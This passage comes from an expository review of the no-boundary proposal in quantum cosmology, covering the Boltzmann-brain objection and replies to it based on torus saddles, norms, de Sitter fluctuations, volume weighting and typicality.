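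Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, nevertheless use it to remove the preference for too little inflation. Very short inflation probably produces no observers. If the potential is steep enough, every history with enough inflation for observers fails the test. (They write the inequality in the opposite direction, but their argument works only in the direction Maldacena gives.) With such a steep potential, the universe cannot begin directly in slow-roll inflation. It has to begin at a higher local minimum of the potential and tunnel out, forming a bubble in which inflation follows.

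The available numbers make this difficult. If observers need about 60 e-folds, ε must exceed 1/120, or about 0.008. But Godet (2026), in *Inflation and topology from the no-boundary state*, takes an upper limit of about 0.002 from searches for gravitational waves produced during inflation. With ε = 0.002, every history of up to 250 e-folds passes, and the preference for the shortest ones remains. The simple inequality does not hold for every potential, however. Janssen's more general condition depends on the slope over the whole of inflation, so a potential that falls a long way during inflation might still fail.

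The test is also uncertain. Janssen shows that any potential can be altered outside the range that observations probe so that longer histories pass the test. Maldacena treats passing as good evidence that a geometry is allowed, but he does not take failure as proof that it is forbidden, because some geometries that fail give sensible physical answers.

### A universe shaped like a torus

All the weights so far assume that space is a three-dimensional sphere. Godet instead considers a three-torus, where a traveller going far enough in any of three directions returns to the starting point. In real time, such a universe begins at a singularity. A slightly complex-valued version of the geometry closes smoothly, because one of the circles around the torus shrinks to a point, like the circles around the centre of a disc.

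A single saddle of this kind has a small weight, but there are infinitely many. The circle that shrinks can wind any whole number of times around each of the three directions, provided the three numbers have no common factor. Godet added up all the saddles and integrated over the possible shapes of the torus. The exponential disappeared, leaving a total weight proportional to 1/V.

To gain one more e-fold, the inflaton has to start where V is larger by a factor of exp(2ε). If ε is constant, the probability of 𝒩 e-folds is therefore

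P(𝒩) = 2ε exp(−2ε𝒩)

and the chance of more than 60 is the integral of this from 60 upwards, exp(−120ε). For ε = 0.005 that is exp(−0.6), or about 55 per cent. With Godet's limit of 0.002 it is at least 79 per cent, and the average is at least 250 e-folds. Shorter inflation is still more probable, but at ε = 0.005 each extra e-fold costs only 1 per cent, compared with a factor of about exp(10⁹) on the sphere. Constant ε corresponds to an exponential potential, which observations have ruled out. Godet uses it as a solvable approximation.

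The result helps only if space is a torus, and the same wavefunction gives spheres far more weight than tori. Godet offers two possible solutions. The first relies on calculations by Jordan Cotler and Kristan Jensen in which the norm of the no-boundary state on a sphere is zero, which suggests that the state should be discarded as unphysical. Discarding it would still leave another shape, a two-sphere combined with a circle, whose weight of exp(16π²/V) also exceeds that of the torus.

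The second is to use the real-time path of integration, which suppresses every individual saddle. The torus then dominates because it has infinitely many saddles. However, Feldbrugge and his co-authors found that this approach produces runaway gravitational waves on the sphere, and Godet's calculation for the microwave background assumes the normal spectrum of fluctuations. The torus saddles also fail the Kontsevich–Segal–Witten test, so Godet's reply is incompatible with Nomura and Ugajin's.

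Godet does not discuss a universe that begins empty with today's dark energy. If the 1/V rule applied there too, an empty torus would outweigh an inflating one by the ratio of their energy densities, about 10¹¹² with Page's numbers, which is tiny compared with exp(10^122.44). Even the most probable brain in Page's estimates, with a probability of exp(−10⁴²), would be too rare to make up the difference, unless the empty universe lasted long enough for brains to have an enormous number of chances to form. The torus might therefore resolve Susskind's main argument as well as the version about too little inflation, but nobody has yet justified ignoring the shapes with larger weights.

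### Whether to divide by the norms

In February 2026, Abdalla and colleagues challenged the step from amplitudes to probabilities, on which every weight in the dispute depends. In quantum mechanics, the probability of finding a state ∅ to be in a state J is

P = |⟨J|∅⟩|² / (⟨J|J⟩ ⟨∅|∅⟩)

Here ∅ is the no-boundary state and J describes a closed universe at one moment. Hartle and Hawking calculated the numerator and assumed that ⟨J|J⟩, the norm of J, was the same for every universe. Abdalla and his co-authors calculated this norm with the same path integral and found that it varies enormously.

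The norm is a sum over geometries with two boundaries, one for each copy of J. In some of these geometries the boundaries belong to two separate caps, which together contribute the same large factor, exp(24π²/V), as the numerator. In others a thin slab of spacetime connects the boundaries, without any large exponential. Dividing gives

P = 1 / (1 + connected/disconnected) ≈ 1 − exp(−24π²/V)

up to numerical factors. The probability is therefore almost exactly one for an inflating universe and even closer to one for empty de Sitter space. These cannot be the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives, which would have to add up to one. They mean that the states are nearly parallel to the no-boundary state and to one another, so the theory barely distinguishes between the universes. In a second interpretation, which treats the path integral as an average over many theories, the probability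 is exactly one.

This eliminates the prediction of an empty universe, which the authors estimate the old method favored over ours by a factor of about exp(10¹²³). It also eliminates the predictions that had attracted support, including the low initial entropy and the small early fluctuations. The same rule makes the probability of a transition between any two states of a closed universe nearly one. The authors acknowledge that this contradicts even the most basic quantum experiments, which suggests that the rule needs changing.

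One reply is to subtract from each state the part that is parallel to the no-boundary state, which is equivalent to keeping only geometries that connect the two boundaries. Different universes then become distinguishable. But by construction they have no overlap with the no-boundary state, so the no-boundary proposal gives every universe a probability of zero and is still ruled out.

Nomura and Ugajin argue against dividing by these norms. An observation takes place at some moment, which one has to identify with a physical clock, and they argue that one can describe this only in a larger space of states, before imposing the constraints of general relativity. In that space, different configurations are distinct alternatives with ordinary norms. The path integral gives the coefficient of each configuration in the state of the universe, and its squared magnitude is a relative probability. One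 should divide only by the sum of these relative probabilities over all possible outcomes, which is the same for each outcome.

This restores useful predictions and avoids the conflict with ordinary experiments, which is a strong reason to prefer it. But the choice of the larger space is an extra postulate, whereas Abdalla and his co-authors take their norms from the path integral. Nomura and Ugajin's rule also brings back the old weights. They accept that a universe created directly in today's vacuum outweighs one created at their higher minimum by about exp(10¹²⁰). To avoid Susskind's conclusion, they have to assume that Boltzmann brains do not form in empty de Sitter space.

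## Replies that change which observers are counted

Even if empty de Sitter space has the weight that Page calculated, that weight is a problem for the no-boundary proposal only if observers form there and their experiences bear on what we should expect to see. Defenders of the proposal have disputed both conditions.

### Whether empty de Sitter space fluctuates

One of Page's eight replies is that, for some unknown reason, fluctuations in empty de Sitter space cannot produce observers. Making such observers somewhat rarer would not be enough, because even for the most demanding brain he considered, the suppression exponent would have to be about 10⁵³ times larger to cancel the weight of empty space. The mechanism he tried is that an observer might need a nonzero amount of some conserved quantity whose total in empty space is zero. But a fluctuation could put some of that quantity where the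 observer is and the opposite amount elsewhere, so the idea works only if each observer fills all of space. Page could not rule out this reply but called it "rather far-fetched".

Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack made a better case for it in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014). They distinguish uncertainty from change. The electron in an undisturbed hydrogen atom has no definite position, and measuring it in many such atoms would give scattered results. But the atom's state is stationary, so nothing happens in it. A fluctuation is an event only if the state evolves or something out of equilibrium records the outcome. The de Sitter vacuum is stationary and contains no recording device. On this view, its temperature describes what a thermometer would read if one were there, and no brain ever forms.

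Their argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which an event is a branching of the wavefunction. It also requires the region inside the horizon to settle permanently into its vacuum, with disturbances crossing the horizon and never returning. This can happen only if the number of possible quantum states is infinite. If the number is finite, as Dyson, Kleban and Susskind assumed, the state never settles, and Poincaré recurrences eventually produce Boltzmann brains again. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the entropy of de Sitter space accounts for all possible quantum states.

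Nomura and Ugajin reason similarly. A detector accelerating through empty flat space registers heat, but they point out that this does not mean the vacuum can "think", because the heat appears only in the response of some other system. They say the density fluctuations from inflation, which grew into real galaxies, are not a counterexample. Those fluctuations become physical when inflation ends or when a material detector is present, and neither condition holds in empty de Sitter space.

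Nomura and Ugajin's cosmology requires that Boltzmann brains be absent, and they describe this absence as a statement about the dynamics of an underlying theory that nobody yet has. They also expect a universe with positive vacuum energy to have a finite number of states, which would keep their total probability finite. The argument of Boddy and her co-authors does not rule out Boltzmann brains when the number of states is finite, so Nomura and Ugajin need a separate reason why brains do not form.

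If either argument is right, Susskind's main objection fails, however large the weight of empty space, because empty space contains no observers.

### The future of our own universe

Page had another reason to hope that fluctuations cannot form observers. If they can, Boltzmann brains should outnumber ordinary observers in our own universe once it has expanded for about 10⁶⁰ years.

The universe could avoid this by ending at a definite time before then. Random decay would have to be much faster, because it removes a fixed fraction of space in each interval while expansion multiplies whatever remains. Page found that if the half-life exceeds about 20 billion years, expansion adds volume faster than decay removes it. The expected volume of spacetime and the expected number of Boltzmann brains are then both infinite. Unless something else prevents brains from forming, our universe should therefore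 be likely to decay on a timescale not much longer than its present age.

The acceleration could also end if a slowly rolling field causes it, instead of a cosmological constant. The field could roll down to negative energy and make the universe collapse. Observations in 2006 ruled out such a collapse only for roughly the next 26 billion years. Page thought this scenario would need extraordinary fine-tuning, because anthropic selection may explain why the field's energy is so low but not why its slope is so gentle.

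Cumrun Vafa has since argued from conjectures about string theory that a metastable de Sitter phase cannot last much longer than about two trillion years, as Bianchi, Cacciatori and colleagues (2026) report in their editorial to *Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities*. That limit is short enough to prevent a surplus of Boltzmann brains if it is a strict deadline, but about a hundred times too long if it is the half-life of a random decay.

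Neither kind of ending answers Susskind's challenge by itself, since the challenge does not depend on a long lifetime.

### Infinite numbers of observers

In another reply, Page grants that brains form in empty space. He suggests that inflation might still make the universe so large that its ordinary observers outnumber these fluctuation observers, even after one multiplies each number by the weight of the universe concerned.

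This seems possible if inflation is eternal. Quantum fluctuations push the inflaton down its potential in some regions and up in others. The regions where it moves up expand faster, so inflation always continues somewhere and the volume grows without limit. Page noted that the energy density need not exceed the Planck density, although keeping it below that might require fine-tuning if the potential rises forever. Inflation could also start at the flat top of a hill in the potential, where the field can stay for an arbitrarily long time.

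Empty de Sitter space also expands forever, and if it keeps producing Boltzmann brains, their number is unlimited too. The reply works only if something limits the lifetime of empty space without limiting inflation.

If both numbers of observers are infinite, their ratio depends on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers seem to be even in the usual order, but only a third do if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, even though every number still appears once. Cosmologists have not agreed on an order for counting observers, a difficulty called the measure problem. Page gives an example of how much the choice matters. Gary Gibbons and Neil Turok made a classical measure finite by treating universes as identical if they are too flat for us to tell apart. They found that long inflation is exponentially improbable, but inflation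 is probable with other cut-offs.

Page also listed the possibility that a solution to the measure problem will deal with the large weight of empty space too, but he saw no particular reason to expect this. A counting rule compares observers within a universe or a collection of universes, whereas the weight of empty space comes from the action of a single saddle.

### Volume weighting

Hawking (2007), in *Volume Weighting in the No Boundary Proposal*, offered a specific counting rule. The wavefunction gives the probability of an entire universe, but we see only a Hubble volume, the region within about one Hubble length of us. Since each e-fold multiplies the volume by e³, N e-folds give a universe about exp(3N) times as many Hubble volumes. Hawking argued that the probability of observing a given history is therefore

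P = |Ψ|² exp(3N)

In *The No-Boundary Measure of the Universe* (2007), Hartle, Hawking and Hertog derived the same factor by adding up the places where our Hubble volume could be. They assumed that our data are detailed enough to occur only once in each universe.

One can test the rule on the potential V = ½m²φ². Written in terms of N, the no-boundary weight is exp(3π/(2m²N)), and with Page's value for m the weighted probability becomes

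P(N) ∝ exp(3N + 2.1 × 10¹²/N)

| E-folds N | Exponent from the wavefunction | Exponent from volume |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 150 |
| 840,000 | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁶ |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 150 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 3 | 2.0 × 10¹² |

The probability falls as the number of e-folds, N, increases to about 840,000, and then rises. A universe with N e-folds is as probable as one with about 7 × 10¹¹/N, so 50 e-folds are as probable as 14 billion, and one is as probable as 700 billion. Long inflation becomes more probable than the very shortest only as N approaches 10¹². At about that value, the starting density reaches the Planck density and the calculation stops being reliable.

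Hawking judged that potentials of this kind would still overwhelmingly favour short inflation. In a longer paper, *The Classical Universes of the No-Boundary Quantum State*, Hartle, Hawking and Hertog (2008) excluded universes that collapse within 14 billion years, which removes those with fewer than about five e-folds. They then found a slight preference for long inflation, but it comes from universes that begin close to the Planck density.

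Hawking preferred potentials with a broad saddle point, a nearly flat place from which the field can roll down in only one direction. There the number of e-folds N can be large while the potential V hardly changes, so the volume factor dominates well below the Planck density. He concluded that inflation began at such a place. According to Hartle and colleagues, few saddle points would be broad enough, because the field has to change by about a Planck unit across them.

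Volume weighting may therefore remove the preference for too little inflation, but the preference for empty de Sitter space is much harder to remove. To offset a weight of exp(10^122.44), an inflating universe needs 3N ≈ 10^122.44, or about 10¹²² e-folds. With the quadratic potential, inflation would have to start at around 10¹⁰⁹ times the Planck density. Hawking avoided the comparison by dismissing empty universes as candidates for the one we observe, which assumes that no brains form in them.

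Hartle and colleagues found a restriction on nearly empty universes. For realistic values of m and Λ, a universe with only a little of the inflaton field does not behave classically, so it gets no probability as a classical history. A universe behaves classically only if it has a substantial amount of the field or none at all. The restriction therefore does not exclude the saddle in Susskind's argument, which has none.

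### Counting our data at least once

Multiplying by volume fails when the volume is infinite. Hartle and Hertog (2009), in *Replication Regulates Volume Weighting in Quantum Cosmology*, replaced the volume with a probability. Let p be the chance that our data, including a physical description of us, occur in any one Hubble volume. In a universe with n Hubble volumes, the chance that they occur at least once is

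1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If np is much less than one, this is roughly np, which reproduces volume weighting. If np is much greater than one, it levels off at one, because extra volume adds no weight to a universe that already contains our data. The result stays finite even when n is infinite.

For example, suppose that a small universe with 10 Hubble volumes has a probability of 99 per cent, and a large one with 10,000 has a probability of 1 per cent. If p is one in a billion, neither universe is likely to contain our data, and the chance that we live in the large one is about 91 per cent. If p is one half, both almost certainly contain our data, and the chance goes back to about 1 per cent.

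The amount of inflation we should expect therefore depends on p, the probability of our data. Nobody can calculate p, which depends on the accidents of biological evolution, but Hartle and Hertog needed only an upper limit. A map of the microwave background from the WMAP satellite contains about a million bits, which puts p below 2^(−10⁶). Volume weighting holds over the whole range of the quadratic model only if p is far below exp(−10¹²), so the map is not enough. They pointed out that a commercial quantum random number generator, left running for a year, would produce a string with a probability of about 10^(−10¹³). Including that string in the data makes p small enough for volume weighting to apply.

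In that model they set the cosmological constant to zero, which excluded empty de Sitter space. If empty space is included, their formula cannot make inflation more probable. The probability that our data occur at least once cannot exceed one, so inflating universes keep at most their original weight of exp(10^10.6). Empty space loses only the factor for assembling a brain that holds the same data, and even the least likely of Page's brains leaves nearly all of its weight intact.

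Hartle, Hawking and Hertog (2010) suggested in *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* that predictions need no measure beyond the quantum state, except for an assumption that we are typical. In their simple model, every Hubble volume in a given universe has the same observable properties, so it doesn't matter which copy of our data is ours. But this does matter if a universe contains both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains with the same data. If there are infinitely many copies, we cannot even give each an equal probability of being ours.

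### Whether we should assume that we are typical

Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued against the assumption of typicality in *Are We Typical?* (2007). Suppose that Jupiter is lifeless according to one theory, and that trillions of intelligent beings live in its atmosphere according to another. Humans would be extremely atypical under the second theory, but finding that we are human is no evidence against it, because both theories predict that humans exist. It would be evidence only if some process had picked us at random from all intelligent beings, and we have no reason to think that one did. Hartle and Srednicki argued that a theory should be judged by the probability it gives that our data exist at all.

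This would undercut Susskind's conclusion. Empty de Sitter space will almost certainly produce our data somewhere if it lasts long enough and fluctuates, and so will a sufficiently large inflating universe. Our data would then be about equally probable under the no-boundary proposal and under a rival that favours inflation, so they could not be evidence against either.

But the same reasoning protects theories that we would normally reject. In a large enough universe, some astronomers will measure almost any temperature for the microwave background through a freak error. If all that matters is whether a result occurs somewhere, no measurement can count against any theory of such a universe. Hartle's later work adds an explicit assumption about which of the copies of our data is ours. In *The Observer Strikes Back*, Hartle and Hertog (2015) write that observation tests this assumption and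 the theory together. The simplest assumption is that every copy is equally likely to be ours, but a defender of the no-boundary proposal could assign Boltzmann brains zero probability. Hartle and Hertog did this in 2009 by assuming that all the copies were "non-deluded ordinary observers".

We have a good reason to exclude deluded observers. We believe in quantum theory and the cosmological constant because of evidence we remember. If most observers with our memories are random fluctuations, those memories probably do not come from real experiments, and we lose our reason to believe the theory that led to this conclusion. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable. He argues that nobody can consistently accept both the theory and the evidence for it, but he does not claim that this proves the theory false. His argument needs a weaker assumption than Page's because it compares us only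 with observers who share our memories.

A defender can respond that we should therefore assume our memories are accurate and keep the theory. This does not solve the problem, because some fluctuations contain real stars and galaxies. In Susskind's picture, the weight of de Sitter space is about equal to its number of microscopic states, all about equally likely, so the weight of any given kind of state is roughly the number of states of that kind. Dyson and her colleagues estimated that about exp(10¹⁰⁰) states look like the present universe, while the weight of an inflating universe is only about exp(10¹⁰). Most observers who see a real sky would therefore still live in a fluctuation. To avoid this, the defender has to exclude every world that did not begin with inflation, which assumes the history that the no-boundary proposal was meant to explain.

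### Putting the observer into the quantum state

All of these replies calculate the weights of universes first and consider observers afterwards. In *Sphere amplitudes and observing the universe's size*, Blommaert and Levine (2025) instead include an observer in the path integral from the start. They use sine dilaton gravity, a model with one dimension of space and one of time. Space is a circle, and they ask what its circumference is likely to be.

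Squaring the wavefunction joins two caps into a sphere. In this model, the sphere's contribution falls as the inverse square of the circle's length, so it gives small universes more weight. A cylinder connecting the two copies of the wavefunction also contributes. It does not give small universes more weight, but it matters only when the circle is exponentially long.

Including an observer changes this because the observer's worldline, its path through spacetime, cannot just stop. It would have nowhere to end on a cap, so Blommaert and Levine drop the caps. That leaves only the cylinder, where the worldline can run from one copy of the wavefunction to the other. The probability is then the same for every length.

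This result would remove the exponential factor behind Susskind's challenge if it carried over to four dimensions, but Blommaert and Levine do not claim that it does. A flat distribution makes no useful prediction about size. The preference for small universes comes from quantum corrections in their model, whereas in realistic inflation it comes from the action of the saddle. Their observer can also receive signals from the whole of space, which is unlikely in a realistic universe.

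The observer in this model is an immortal particle, which is the model's most serious limitation for this dispute. Real observers come into existence, and a Boltzmann brain does so in empty space. Once a worldline can begin and end, it can fit on a cap, and nothing obvious prevents the large weight from returning.

Thomas Hertog has described a different result in four dimensions. According to Bianchi and colleagues, he represents the observer by the information in a map of the microwave background. When the data are detailed enough, the most probable history changes abruptly from one with little inflation to one that begins deep in eternal inflation.

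The formula for data occurring at least once behaves similarly. In the quadratic model, a universe with 50 e-folds has a weight of about exp(4 × 10¹⁰), while one with extremely long inflation has a weight close to one but almost certainly contains our data. The longer inflation therefore becomes more probable once p falls below roughly exp(−4 × 10¹⁰), which requires about 60 billion bits of data, or 8 gigabytes. The same data would not be enough to overcome the preference for empty de Sitter space. A fluctuation could produce 8 gigabytes of records in an object far lighter than a galaxy, and even the improbability of a fluctuation assembling a whole galaxy is much smaller than the factor by which the weighting favors empty space.
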